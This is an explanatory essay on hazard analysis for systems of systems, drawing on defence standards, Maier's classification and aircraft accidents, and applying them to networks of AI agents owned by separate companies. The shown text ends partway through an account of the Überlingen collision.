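# Hazard analysis for systems of systems, and how well it carries over to interacting AI agents

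## What a system of systems is, and how hazards arise between its parts

A system of systems is a set of systems that different owners have connected to do something together. Each one, called a constituent system, is useful on its own and is run by its own owner. The usual examples are missile defence networks, air traffic systems and interconnected power grids. The engineers responsible for these networks practise hazard analysis, a systematic search for what could go wrong before it does. Most of their methods were developed for single machines with one owner, and they fit networks poorly. Anyone who connects AI software belonging to several companies now faces a similar difficulty.

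The smallest case has two constituents. A surveillance aircraft acts as forward observer for a destroyer armed with Tomahawk missiles, and its crew sends the wrong target coordinates. The destroyer's crew enters them accurately, the missile flies normally, and it hits civilians or friendly troops. *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique* (Redmond, 2007), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, uses a similar case to show how connecting systems adds new routes to an accident. The destroyer could always have fired at the wrong target through its own error, but now bad data from the aircraft can lead to the same event, and the destroyer's crew could inspect every part of their ship without finding that cause. The aircraft's error, in turn, harms people only if someone fires on the coordinates it sent.

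Engineers use some terms more narrowly than other people do. A system is a collection of elements that together produce results the elements could not produce alone. A failure occurs when a part does not operate as its designers intended. A mishap, the US military's word for an accident, is an event that injures or kills people, destroys or damages property, or damages the environment. A hazard is a state or set of conditions that can lead to a mishap. Redmond gives an example from golf, where players call the bunker itself a hazard. To a safety engineer, the hazard is a ball lying close enough to the bunker that the player is tempted to hit over it, together with a headwind strong enough to drop it short. Several hazards can lead to the same mishap. For example, a reactor can melt down because its control rods fail or because its coolant pumps do. In the destroyer case, the mishap is the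 missile striking the wrong people, and the hazard is wrong coordinates reaching a ship whose crew will act on them.

### Independence as the test

Taken literally, "system of systems" is too broad a term. It would include a personal computer, because the disk drive, monitor and processor are each systems. Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, raised this objection and sought a definition that would distinguish systems of systems from other systems.

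Engineers usually cite him for a list of five characteristics, which Sage and Cuppan (2001), in *On the Systems Engineering and Management of Systems of Systems*, spell out:

- Operational independence: if someone takes the whole apart, the constituents can still do useful work.
- Managerial independence: the constituents do in fact operate for purposes of their own, and their owners generally acquire them separately.
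- Geographic distribution: the constituents are often far apart, and often exchange information but little matter or energy.
- Emergent behaviour: the whole does things that no constituent does.
- Evolutionary development: the whole is never finished, because people add, remove and change parts as they gain experience with it.

Sage and Cuppan accept as a system of systems anything that has all or most of these five characteristics. Maier's 1998 article is stricter. It requires both kinds of independence, the first two characteristics, as its only tests, and explicitly rejects distance and complexity as tests. *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an entry in the systems engineering profession's reference work, SEBoK, reflects this difference by calling the five "characteristics (not criteria)" and treating the two kinds of independence as the distinguishing ones.

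His reason is that a class of systems deserves a name only if its members make different demands on the people who design, build or run them. In an air defence network of radars, missile batteries and command posts, distance limits the kinds of link that engineers can build and how fast those links can be. But if one authority buys and commands the whole network, it makes little difference to the overall design whether the equipment sits on a single warship or across hundreds of square miles. If independent organisations supply and command the pieces, the designer can no longer decide most things, even when all the pieces are on one ship.

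Maier also describes the problems that arise when a project meets one test and fails the other. His example is the International Space Station as it stood in 1998. Separate national agencies independently managed the development of the modules, so NASA had limited influence over whether a given module would arrive on time or at all. But the modules depended closely on each other in operation, and without one particular Russian component none of the others could stay in orbit. More generally, Maier argues that designers who overestimate their control will remove duplicate functions to save money, and then have no backup when a participant withdraws.

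The designer of a system of systems controls the interfaces, the defined connections over which one system sends another commands, data or responses. Maier says that the interfaces are the architecture, and he repeats an older rule of the trade, "The greatest dangers are also at the interfaces." How much authority anyone has beyond the interfaces varies a good deal from one network to another, and analysts establish this early in an analysis.

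AI agents can meet both tests. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps and can act through tools or messages. A retailer might run one that reorders stock, a wholesaler might run another that quotes prices and accepts orders, and a third company might update the underlying models on its own schedule. Each agent would still do useful work without the other, and nobody could order changes to the whole combined system. By Maier's tests, a dozen agents that one developer builds, runs and can switch off together form an ordinary system, however complex their interactions. Their developer can rewrite the whole system, which neither the retailer nor the wholesaler can do with theirs.

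### Emergent behaviour and plain surprise

In engineering, emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole system that comes from interaction between its constituents and belongs to no single one of them. It can be planned, as when an air defence network varies which of its radars are transmitting so that an enemy has trouble targeting any one of them. This requires several radars, because a single radar has no others to alternate with.

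In his slides *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, adds that describing the behaviour of the whole may take words that don't apply to the parts, which is a useful sign to look for. In an example he borrows from the researchers Black and Koopman, "no collisions" is an obvious safety goal for a self-driving car, but "collision" means nothing for the brakes, the steering or the accelerator taken separately. An engineer who writes requirements for each of those components may therefore have nowhere to state that goal.

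Whether a behaviour is emergent is a different question from whether anyone saw it coming. A single program with a bug can astonish its owner although nothing has emerged from anything. Emergent behaviour, for its part, may be expected or unexpected, and it may help or harm:

| | Beneficial | Detrimental |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | The reason for connecting the systems: radars that take turns transmitting | A known trap that design rules can avoid: traffic collapse on a computer network |
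| Unexpected | A welcome surprise: the World Wide Web, planned for exchanging scientific data, turns into a marketplace | A harmful interaction that nobody has yet seen |

Hazard analysis mainly tries to move hazards from the bottom right-hand cell of the table to the cell above it. Deadlock, a classic fault in computing, made that move decades ago because programmers came to understand it, although the programs themselves behaved as before. Suppose that one kind of booking program locks the payment record and then the seat, so that no other program can interfere, while a second kind locks them in the opposite order. Any number of programs of the same kind can run together without trouble. If the two kinds are mixed, sooner or later one program will hold the payment record while another holds the seat, and each will wait forever for the other to release its lock. This baffled the people who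 first ran several programs at once. By about 1970 there was a full explanation, and computing students now learn standard ways to avoid the problem.

Rushby suspects that this is most of the story. Faced with failures that nobody predicted from the components or the design, he asks "Emergent or just unexpected?" and answers that it is probably the latter. He traces such failures to ignorance of three things: what people will require of the finished whole, what each component can do, and how the components can interact. He gives the last of these a compact form. Write A∥B for components A and B running together, and ⊢ for "provably has the property". Engineers establish that

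A∥B ⊢ P and A∥C ⊢ Q.

They then connect all three, and some behaviour of C that has no bearing on Q disturbs the exchange between A and B, so that

A∥B∥C ⊬ P.

Property P no longer holds, even though A and B are behaving correctly and so is C with respect to Q. Checking the connections in pairs would not have revealed this failure. Rushby says this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines. Agents from different companies don't form a complete system that could be certified in the same way, because the set of connected agents may change from week to week.

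His view makes emergence seem less special, but it is fairly encouraging for hazard analysis. A systematic search can reduce ignorance, though it cannot show that none is left.

### Redmond's kinds of hazard

Redmond narrows the search by sorting hazards by how the harm travels. He first sets aside single-system hazards, which belong to one constituent and would exist even if that constituent worked alone. An example is a fault in the destroyer's own fire control that sends a missile astray. All other hazards are emergent, meaning that an analyst cannot attribute them to a single constituent, and he divides them into five kinds.

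In an interface hazard, a failure or partial performance in one system passes through a defined interface and causes a mishap in another, possibly after travelling through a third. The wrong coordinates sent to the destroyer are the standard example. A proximity hazard travels by a path other than a defined interface. For example, a powerful radar may add enough electrical noise to corrupt a nearby system's data link. An analyst working from a diagram of the defined interfaces would find no line between the two systems.

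A resource hazard arises when there is too little of a resource that systems share, or when two systems claim the same part of it. In one of Redmond's examples, so many drones fly in one area that the radio bandwidth runs out and one of them loses its control link. In another, an automated air traffic system allocates the same airspace to two aircraft.

Reconfiguration hazards arise while a system of systems is changing from one arrangement to another. In the US Ballistic Missile Defense System, Redmond's main case study, more than one command centre can control an interceptor missile. One centre might put an interceptor into a maintenance state. A second centre might then detect an incoming missile, take over the interceptor and try to launch it without knowing what state it is in. The danger exists only during the handover and for a short while after, so an analyst could study the arrangements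 before and after the change, find both acceptable, and miss the hazard.

The last kind is the interoperability hazard, in which one system interprets another's command, data or response differently from how the sender meant it. Some systems measure bearings from true north, some from magnetic north, and some from due east. If a ship that measures from due east receives a bearing from an aircraft that measures from true north, the ship will aim a quarter-turn away from the target. Both systems have worked as specified, so making either more reliable would not prevent the error.

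Much of ordinary hazard analysis begins from failures, so it can miss hazards that arise when every component is working as intended. In the standard report that Redmond describes, the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and the hazard that results from each. With the mismatched bearings, no component has failed, so the analyst has nothing to list and never reaches the hazard. Interoperability hazards are the clearest example, but there are others. A radar can interfere with its neighbour while working normally, and each of the drones may be requesting no more bandwidth than it needs.

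Redmond says that the vast majority of hazards in a system of systems are interface, proximity and resource hazards, but he gives no count, and his analysis procedure covers only interface hazards. The proportions may well be different for AI agents. Agents often send each other requests in ordinary language, and a receiver can reasonably misread a correct request far more easily than a bearing in degrees.

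### Whether connection creates new accidents

Redmond makes one further claim, and a good deal of his method depends on it. Integration creates new hazards, he argues, but no new mishaps. As he puts it in terms of sets, for constituents A, B and so on:

mishaps of the whole = mishaps of A ∪ mishaps of B ∪ …

hazards of the whole ≠ hazards of A ∪ hazards of B ∪ …

The argument is that a mishap occurs only if some system controls or creates energy and releases it unsafely. Connecting systems adds no new source of energy, so any mishap that can happen to the connected whole could already have happened to one of its parts, although connection may make it far more likely. For example, a mishap that was nearly impossible for the destroyer alone might become a serious possibility once the ship takes targets from elsewhere.

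If this claim is right, it saves the analyst of the whole system a great deal of work. The owner of each constituent should already have a list of its possible mishaps, so the analyst can combine the lists and start looking for new causes. We can test the claim on three accidents, each further removed from missiles than the last.

In a mid-air collision, each aircraft has energy from its own speed and height, whether or not the other is there. An aircraft alone in the sky cannot collide with another, but a hazard analysis of a single aircraft can still cover the collision if its categories are broad enough. Redmond describes an air crash in general as an uncontrolled release of the energy that comes from being at altitude, and a mid-air collision fits that description. A more specific list would include "strikes another aircraft" only if the analyst had considered traffic. Aviation analysts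 do consider traffic, so in practice the analysis of a single aircraft would include the hazard either way.

A regional blackout is harder to fit to the premise that harm comes from a release of energy. It harms people mostly by cutting off their energy supply, so that ventilators and water pumps stop and food in freezers spoils. The premise still covers some injuries, such as those at junctions where the traffic lights are out, because the moving cars supply the energy. But counting the spoiled food as the result of a release of energy would make the term so broad that it excluded nothing. Loss of supply is already on every power company's list of mishaps, so to some extent the blackout is not a new one. However, each company lists the loss of its own area while its neighbours still have power to lend. The loss of the whole region at once, with no neighbour able to help, may not be on any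 company's list.

The third accident is invented. A supplier's invoicing agent states amounts in cents, and a customer's payment agent reads them as euros. An invoice for €480 goes out as 48,000, and the customer's agent pays €48,000. Another agent, which manages the supplier's cash, finds a surplus and uses it to pay two of the supplier's creditors early. Their agents spend the money on materials. By the time a person notices, the excess has passed through several companies, and one of them cannot give it back. The first step is purely an interoperability hazard, the same mistake as the mismatched bearings. Nothing in this example releases energy, but someone loses a lot of money, and Redmond's own definition of a mishap includes loss of property.

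The gap is visible in his wording. When he defines a mishap, he writes that "[m]ost systems control or produce some form of energy", which is true and allows for exceptions. When he argues that there are no new mishaps, he assumes that every system must have energy. The difference doesn't matter for missile defence, but it leaves his argument without support for software that moves money.

The premise does not hold in general even if it is restated in terms of capability instead of energy, so that every mishap uses some power to do harm that a constituent already held. The restated premise covers the first mistaken payment, because the customer's agent could always have paid the wrong sum. But suppose that one agent can read confidential medical records but can't send anything outside the hospital, and that another can publish to a public website but can't see any records. If a channel connects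 them, they can together publish a patient's diagnosis. Neither agent could have done this alone, so neither owner would have had reason to list it as a hazard. Redmond himself accepts that connected systems perform functions that none of them could perform separately. When harm doesn't depend on energy, there is no reason to expect all of these new functions to be harmless.

Pooling the owners' lists is therefore still a sensible start when the danger is physical and the energy has an identifiable holder. For AI agents that handle money, records or access to other systems, the analyst has to make a new list of losses for the connected whole before looking for causes. Some entries will have to come from people who own none of the agents, such as the patient in the hospital's records.

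## Setting the boundary and finding out who can change what

Hazard analysis of a system of systems starts by listing which systems take part, who owns each one, which of them could affect each other, and who can order a change to each. For a single machine, the designer's drawings supply most of this, and the designer can order any change. With several owners, there may be no drawing of the whole, and who can order changes can determine how useful the rest of the analysis is. If the only way to remove a hazard is to change someone else's system, the analyst needs to know early whether the owner will make the change.

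In the invented purchasing network below, a manufacturer of electric motors buys copper wire from a supplier. Five organisations run the three AI agents and two conventional services that handle the purchase.

| Constituent | Owner | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Buying agent | Manufacturer | Watches the stock of wire, asks for quotes, places orders and instructs the bank to pay |
| Selling agent | Supplier | Quotes prices, accepts orders and arranges transport |
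| Booking agent | Carrier | Reserves space on lorries and reports collection and delivery |
| Payment service | Bank | Carries out payment instructions and reports them to payer and payee |
| Price-data service | Data company | Publishes metal and fuel prices to any subscriber |

Each owner updates its system when it likes, without telling the others. The manufacturer's purchasing manager approves any order above €50,000, and smaller orders go through without human review. The manufacturer commissioned the analysis.

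People belong in the inventory too. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, requires analysts of a system of systems to treat the human as an element of it, with inputs and outputs like any other. So the inventory includes the purchasing manager and any bank staff who can stop a payment.

The analyst next lists the connections between constituents. With n constituents there are n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, which makes ten here, and seven are in use. The price-data service feeds both the buying agent and the selling agent. The two agents deal with each other, and each also deals with the carrier and the bank. The analyst lists the three unused pairs too, because an owner can start using one at any time. The carrier, for example, might subscribe to the fuel prices next week.

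Studying pairs of constituents is not enough, as Rushby's three-component case showed. A system of n constituents has 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more, which is 26 for five constituents and 4,083 for twelve. Nobody can study thousands of groups one by one, so the analyst of a larger network needs a way to choose among them.

Some connections won't appear on a diagram of messages. If the buying agent and the selling agent run on the same company's AI model, one update to that model can change how both behave at once. The analyst therefore asks each owner which models, hosting companies and data sources its system depends on.

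The list of systems also has to end somewhere. The data company gets its copper price from a metals exchange, and the exchange has suppliers of its own. A workable rule is to include a system if one of the listed losses could result partly from a change in what it sends, or from its sending nothing, and if somebody in the network could do something about it. For systems outside that boundary, the analyst writes down assumptions that someone can check later, such as "the exchange's published price is correct".

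### Four kinds of authority

Maier divided systems of systems into three kinds, directed, collaborative and virtual, according to how much control a central manager has. Many US military networks fitted none of these. They had managers, goals and funding for the whole, like a directed system, but their constituent systems kept their autonomy, as in a collaborative one. Dahmann and Baldwin (2008) proposed a fourth kind, called acknowledged, for these networks, and the Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* (2008) adopted all four. The last column of this table follows from the definitions but is not part of them.

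| Kind | Who directs the whole | Example | What an analyst can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager, whose purposes normally come first for every constituent | An air defence network under one command | Documents, tests and design changes, on the manager's orders |
| Acknowledged | A manager with goals and funds for the whole, while each constituent keeps its own owner, goals and funds | Military satellite communications (probably) | Time and money for the analysis, but documents and changes only by agreement |
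| Collaborative | Nobody can compel the owners, who cooperate more or less voluntarily towards agreed purposes | The internet | A hearing from the body that sets the standards |
| Virtual | Nobody, and there is no agreed purpose | The World Wide Web, a national economy | Nothing beyond what owners publish or have promised in a contract |

The biggest practical drop in authority is between the first two rows. According to SEBoK's *Architecting Approaches for Systems of Systems*, the owner of a directed system may have the authority and funding to require changes to constituents, whereas in acknowledged and collaborative systems the constituents' owners decide whether to make them. The manager of an acknowledged system can have a budget and an office and still be unable to change a member's software. This was the usual situation in the US military by 2008. The Department of Defense drew on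 18 organisations and programmes for its guide, and most of the systems of systems it identified were acknowledged. It warned that constituent owners are unlikely to take guidance from an engineer they don't control.

The one means of enforcement in a collaborative system is exclusion. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes the internet's technical standards but cannot make anyone follow them. The main network operators provide what enforcement there is by agreeing on whom they will serve. An analyst who finds a dangerous member of such a system may be able to get it disconnected even if they can't get it repaired.

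"Virtual" has two definitions that don't quite match. Maier defines a virtual system of systems as one with no central authority and no agreed purpose. Dahmann and Baldwin describe it as collaborative, except that the systems don't know about each other. Two companies can know each other and still have no common purpose, so it is worth recording both whether systems know about each other and whether they share a purpose. The first matters most for warnings, because an owner who doesn't know that others depend on its system has no reason to tell them about a change.

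The purchasing network is virtual by Maier's definition, because nobody manages the whole and the parties want different things from it, including different prices for the wire. The data company also fits the other definition, since it sells to any subscriber and doesn't know that both sides of a negotiation use its figures. But some parties have more influence over each other than the label suggests. The manufacturer has contracts with its bank and the supplier, and it could ask the supplier for a clause requiring a week's notice before any change to the selling agent. So the analyst should record who has authority over each link as well as over the whole network.

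Suppose the manufacturer builds a team of agents for its own use: one forecasts demand, one compares quotes, one drafts orders and one checks invoices. This is an ordinary system, closest to the directed kind. The agents may misread each other just as badly as the five organisations' systems do, but one engineer can read every message between them, hold their versions fixed during the analysis, and correct a confusion of units everywhere in an afternoon. The manufacturer still lacks full control if the agents run on a model that another company can replace.

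### The cost of overestimating control

According to Maier, designers who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one will count on cooperation across organisational boundaries that doesn't reliably happen. His example is a battle management system that several armed services share. Command procedures may hold the parts together within one service but fail between services, where central control is weaker. A designer can, within limits, require a constituent of a directed system to act against its own interest, but Maier thinks a constituent of a collaborative system is unlikely to do so.

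This matters for safety measures because many of them cost one party money to protect another. Suppose the manufacturer's analyst recommends that the supplier's selling agent pause for an hour before confirming any unusually large order. The supplier would lose some sales, and the benefit would go mostly to the manufacturer. The supplier would have to comply in a directed system, but in the purchasing network it can refuse, so an analyst who marks the hazard as controlled because the recommendation exists has made Maier's mistake. The manufacturer could put the same pause in its own buying agent without asking anyone.

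Agreement can also be unstable. Maier points out that when several parties decide together, their collective preferences may be intransitive, meaning that they can go round in a circle. Suppose the manufacturer, the supplier and the carrier vote on three safety measures:

- The supplier prefers a freeze on updates, then a cap on order size, then human approval.
- The carrier prefers the cap, then approval, then the freeze.
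- The manufacturer prefers approval, then the freeze, then the cap.

Two of the three prefer the freeze to the cap, two prefer the cap to approval, and two prefer approval to the freeze. Whichever measure they adopt, a majority would prefer one of the others, so an analyst can't assume that their agreement on a safeguard will last.

The second misclassification is to treat a virtual system as collaborative. Nobody controls a virtual system's purpose, so new uses can appear at any time. Maier notes that USENET, an early internet discussion network built for exchanging research information, came to carry undesired and even illegal traffic. A system can also change class over time. The internet began as a directed system under a US defence research agency and became collaborative without anyone planning it.

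Sommerville, in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, accepts the general scheme but thinks the names mislead. The name "directed" implies an authority that he says no real organisation has, since management always involves negotiation. He prefers to classify systems of systems by governance, the process that sets goals, policies and constraints. Management, which he treats separately, puts those policies into practice. In an organisational system of systems, one company or body both governs and manages the systems. In a federated one, the owners join a voluntary body and agree to be bound by its decisions. A coalition has no formal governance, only informal cooperation between the people who run the systems.

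His claim about authority seems too strong for software that one firm builds and runs, where a manager can change every part. His distinction between governance and management is still useful, because it prompts the analyst to ask who decided on a promised safeguard and who will install it. Sommerville warns that even in a federation, nobody can guarantee when or whether members will implement a policy. His scheme also shows how little the five owners in the purchasing network cooperate. His example of cooperation in a coalition is that the managers of a data feed don't change its format without notice, and the five owners don't do even that.

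### Whose job the analysis is

In US military procurement, the contract specifies who looks for hazards between systems. The Department of Defense added a procedure for this, Task 209, to MIL-STD-882E in 2012. Task 209 requires a contractor to identify the hazards unique to the system of systems and trace each one to the part of the architecture, the interfaces, the data and the stakeholders involved. The contractor must then assess the risks, recommend measures against them and check that the measures work.

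All this applies only if the contract names Task 209. If a contract calls for the standard without naming a task, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory. Under those, the contractor must consider its own system's interfaces when looking for hazards, but doesn't have to analyze the system of systems as a whole. A contract that includes Task 209 must also list the systems that make up the whole. The customer therefore sets the boundary, and a system the customer forgets to list may not be analyzed.

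Two of the standard's definitions would fit the purchasing network poorly. It defines a system of systems as interdependent systems connected to provide a capability, without mentioning separate owners, so the manufacturer's in-house team of agents would qualify. It also grades financial harm on a military scale, where a loss is "negligible" below $100,000 and "catastrophic" from $10 million. A duplicated order for €50,000 of wire would be in the lowest class, although it might be serious for a small firm. An analyst of commercial agents would need a different scale, which the standard allows with formal approval.

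The current version of MIL-STD-882E is Change 1, which the Department of Defense issued in September 2023 (*System Safety*, 2023). According to DeLuca and Vega (*MIL-STD-882E*, 2024), the change concerned harm to civilians, and a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and might recommend a full revision. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited version E in a safety supplement dated May 2026.

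The Department of Defense intended the 2008 guide for reference only, so it imposes no duties. It sets out seven core tasks for the engineers of a system of systems. Two of them (understanding the systems and their relationships, and monitoring changes) produce much of what an inventory needs, but none of the seven is hazard analysis. George Mason University's *Update to the Department of Defense Systems Engineering Guide* describes a revision that began in 2025 because the guide no longer reflected current research.

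The international standards supply vocabulary and general considerations more than procedure:

- **ISO/IEC/IEEE 21839** covers what the developers of one system should consider at each stage of its life because it will join others. ISO's *System of systems (SoS) considerations in life cycle stages of a system* (2019) expressly leaves out methods and procedures. A revision reached its final draft in April 2026, according to DIN's *System of systems (SoS) considerations in life cycle stages of a system*, an entry in the German standards body's catalogue.
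- **ISO/IEC/IEEE 21840** is guidance on applying the general standard for engineering processes, number 15288, to systems of systems. In many places ISO (2019) simply notes that the ordinary process applies as it stands. DIN's *Guidelines for the utilization of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288* gives April 2026 for the final draft of its revision too.
- **ISO/IEC/IEEE 21841** defines the kinds of system of systems. The contents of ISO's *Taxonomy of systems of systems* (2019) are the same four kinds, with advice on when to use them and their limitations. IEEE (2019), the joint publisher, now marks that edition as superseded by one from 2026.

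Task 209 is the only one of these documents that plainly requires someone to search for hazards between systems, and it works by binding a contractor to a customer. The purchasing network as a whole has no customer. The manufacturer can pay for an analysis, but it can't require the other four owners to take part.

### When a separate analysis is worth the trouble

Some safety researchers doubt that systems of systems need their own methods. They argue that every safety analysis should already be socio-technical, meaning that it covers people and organisations as well as equipment. A proper analysis would then already cover owners, contracts and misunderstandings, so a special method would add only a new name. The international standards give this view some support, since many ordinary engineering processes apply to systems of systems without change.

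In *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?*, Rae and Alexander (2011) agree that researchers were right to question the distinction between large integrated systems and "true" systems of systems. But they also identify circumstances in which existing techniques, including the socio-technical ones, are unreliable at finding certain hazards. Those circumstances apply to only some of what people call systems of systems, and Rae and Alexander expect that applying new techniques everywhere would do more harm than good. They recommend investing cautiously in new techniques and carefully measuring what they cost and what they find.

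An analyst can turn this into a test by asking whether the ordinary analysis has what it needs to be reliable. The questions below are one way to do that. They come from the difficulties described so far, not from a list by Rae and Alexander.

1. Can one team examine the systems at both ends of every connection?
2. Is it somebody's job to analyse the whole, including losses that fall on outsiders?
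3. Will the members and their versions stay as they are until someone reviews the analysis?
4. Have the owners written down what their messages mean, including units and what to assume when no message arrives?

If the answer to all four questions is yes, a good socio-technical analysis should be enough, however large the network is. Any "no" shows where extra work is needed. For the manufacturer's in-house team of agents, the first two answers are clearly yes. The manufacturer can make the third a yes by keeping the agents' versions fixed and the fourth by writing a short specification, which would take far less work than a special analysis.

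The purchasing network fails the first three outright. On the fourth, the link to the bank does fairly well, because a payment instruction has set fields for amount and currency. But the buying and selling agents exchange requests in ordinary language, and "the usual quantity" may mean different things to each. An analyst with a limited budget would start with that exchange and with the price data that both agents use. Following Rae and Alexander's advice on measurement, the analyst would also record the hours spent and the number of hazards that the ordinary analysis had missed. If no missed hazards turn up, the sceptics were right about this network.

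### What agent protocols reveal

Software agents can describe themselves to each other automatically, and these descriptions might supply part of the inventory. Two open protocols are the obvious places to look for them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an AI application to outside tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets agents from different owners pass tasks to each other. The details here come from the 2025 versions, but both protocols change often, so an analyst should check the versions in use.

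When an MCP connection opens, each side gives the protocol version it supports, the name and version of its software, and the optional features it offers. The application can then request a list of tools, with a description and an input format for each. Some servers send a notice when that list changes. In A2A, an agent's owner publishes an "agent card", a file that gives the agent's name, version, skills and address, and explains how to authenticate to it. The card can also name the organisation that provides the agent.

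Agent cards help establish which agents belong to the system, but only among direct neighbours. The supplier's card would show the manufacturer that a selling agent exists and what it offers, but not that the selling agent gets its prices from the same data company as the buying agent. A2A's designers meant agents to be opaque so that companies could cooperate without exposing their internal workings. That is commercially sensible, but it means nobody can map the whole network from the cards.

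Version numbers are weak evidence of whether an agent has changed. The protocol version identifies the message format in use, and the agent's owner chooses the agent's own version number. The supplier could replace the model behind its selling agent, or rewrite the agent's instructions, without changing that number. The buying agent would then be dealing with an agent that behaved differently under the same name, version and list of skills.

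Both protocols can establish who is calling and what that caller may do, such as whether the buying agent may place an order. A contract needs to cover who at the supplier can change the selling agent, how much notice they will give, and whom to phone when it misbehaves.

Maier described a similar limit in the internet of the 1990s. Programmers could offer telephone calls over the internet without asking the people who maintained its protocols, because the protocols would carry any kind of data. That generality also meant the protocols guaranteed neither delay nor error rate, so programmers couldn't promise callers a clear line. Agent protocols make it similarly easy to join a system, but an owner can't get guarantees about behaviour from them because they weren't designed to provide any.

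So the manufacturer's analyst fills in the rest by asking. The supplier and the carrier may well answer a customer's questions about their models, data sources and update plans. The bank will probably send its standard terms. The data company has many subscribers and little reason to make promises to one of them. The Department of Defense noted the same difficulty with services built for many users. The analyst writes "may change without notice" in the data company's row of the inventory, and the manufacturer has to make its buying agent safe on that assumption, for instance by having it hold any order if the copper price has moved more than 10% since the previous day.

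## What accidents in defence and air traffic tell an analyst to look for

The inventory shows which systems connect and who can change them, but no analyst can give every connection equal attention. Past accidents offer some guidance on which to examine first. Four accidents involving aircraft are particularly useful because investigators or scholars have reconstructed what each party knew at the time. In all four, some of the parts that led to the accident were working as their designers intended.

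### Two helicopters over northern Iraq, 1994

After the 1991 Gulf War, a US-led coalition protected Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq and set up a no-fly zone above them. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling the zone shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and the crew of a single AWACS, a radar aircraft used to track and direct air traffic, was controlling both pairs of aircraft.

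*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, gives the fullest account of who knew what. The helicopters entered the zone first, checked in with the AWACS and landed at a town near the border. Half an hour later their crews reported leaving for a town deep inside the zone. As the F-15s entered, the helicopters flew among mountains that hid them from radar, and the symbol marking them as helicopters disappeared from the AWACS screens.

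Two minutes later the lead F-15 pilot picked up a low, slow-moving contact on radar. He queried it with IFF (identification friend or foe), a system in which friendly aircraft automatically return an agreed code. The first type of query got no valid reply. The other type got the right reply, but only for about a second. He reported the contact to the AWACS, whose controllers said they had nothing there. When he reported it again, a controller said he also had a radar return there, but didn't mention that it might be friendly. The pilot flew past to look and mistook the helicopters for Russian-built Hinds, which Iraq used. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman radioed "tally two", which he later testified meant only that he saw two helicopters. The leader took it as a yes, and each pilot shot down one helicopter.

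| Who | What they believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Black Hawk crews | They could enter before fighters had checked the zone, and their IFF code was right | They did have an exemption from the rule, but aircraft inside the zone used a different code |
| F-15 pilots | There were no friendly helicopters in the zone | There were two, and nobody had told the pilots about the exemption |
| AWACS controller for traffic on its way to the zone | The helicopters were near the border | They were deep inside |
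| AWACS controller for the zone itself | Nothing, because nobody had mentioned the helicopters | The other controller had kept them instead of handing them over |
| Commander of the whole operation | Every squadron received the helicopters' schedules | The F-16 pilots he flew with received them, but the F-15 pilots didn't |

The equipment worked as intended, except perhaps for the IFF, since nobody has fully explained the one-second reply.

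Redmond uses the shootdown as an example of an interface hazard. An analyst who reads it that way looks at what passed between the aircraft and what should have. The fighters received neither an IFF reply from the helicopters nor a warning from the AWACS. The natural fixes are to the messages: teaching helicopter crews the right code, requiring controllers to mention any friendly aircraft that might explain a contact, and giving the helicopters radios that the fighters can hear. The Black Hawks got new radios after the accident.

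Leveson and colleagues ask instead why nobody had made sure that these messages would work. They use Leveson's accident model, which also underlies STPA. In this model, an accident results when the people and organisations controlling a process fail to enforce the limits that keep it safe. The analyst looks for such failures at every level, from the pilots up to the commander.

The radios show how the two readings differ. The Black Hawks lacked the F-15s' new anti-jamming radios, so they stayed on the frequency for traffic outside the zone. Staff had described this to the operation's commander as a safety measure. But an F-15 pilot could reach a Black Hawk only by switching off the anti-jamming mode, and the standing orders required this for several other types of aircraft but not for Black Hawks. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking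 their radar onto them, and had asked urgently for a way to talk to the fighters, but nothing changed. New radios would close this gap, but the two services would still update their equipment separately, and the next mismatch might involve something else. On the second reading, the fixes are to make somebody responsible for coordinating Army and Air Force flights, to write procedures for handing over helicopters, and to check that crews follow them. A coordinating post had existed until a reorganisation after September 1991 eliminated it.

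The second reading also explains why the helicopters stayed with the wrong controller. They usually crossed the border only briefly, so AWACS crews had probably stopped handing them over and back because it seemed a waste of effort. This shortcut failed on the day of the accident, when the helicopters flew further in.

The second reading explains more than the first, but it is harder to act on. Leveson and colleagues list a dozen flaws at the command level alone without ranking them, and they were trying out a model that one of them had invented. The fixes to messages are few, easy to check, and need only the sender and receiver to cooperate, whereas most of the organisational fixes need someone with authority over both. The Army and the Air Force had such a commander, but the manufacturer and the supplier in the purchasing network don't, so an analyst who applies the second reading there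 will often find a problem that nobody has the authority to fix.

### Two safeguards over Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, employed by the Swiss company Skyguide, was responsible for both. Both aircraft carried TCAS (traffic alert and collision avoidance system). When two aircraft with TCAS get too close, their units exchange data and advise one crew to climb and the other to descend.

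The controller noticed the conflict late. Counting back from the collision, the sequence was:

- 43 seconds: the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly.
- 36 seconds: TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.
- 29 seconds: the controller, who had received no acknowledgement, told the Tupolev's crew again to descend.
- 13 seconds: the Boeing's crew reported that they were descending on TCAS advice, but the controller, who was busy with another aircraft, didn't take it in.

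The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided just below 35,000 feet, and 71 people died.

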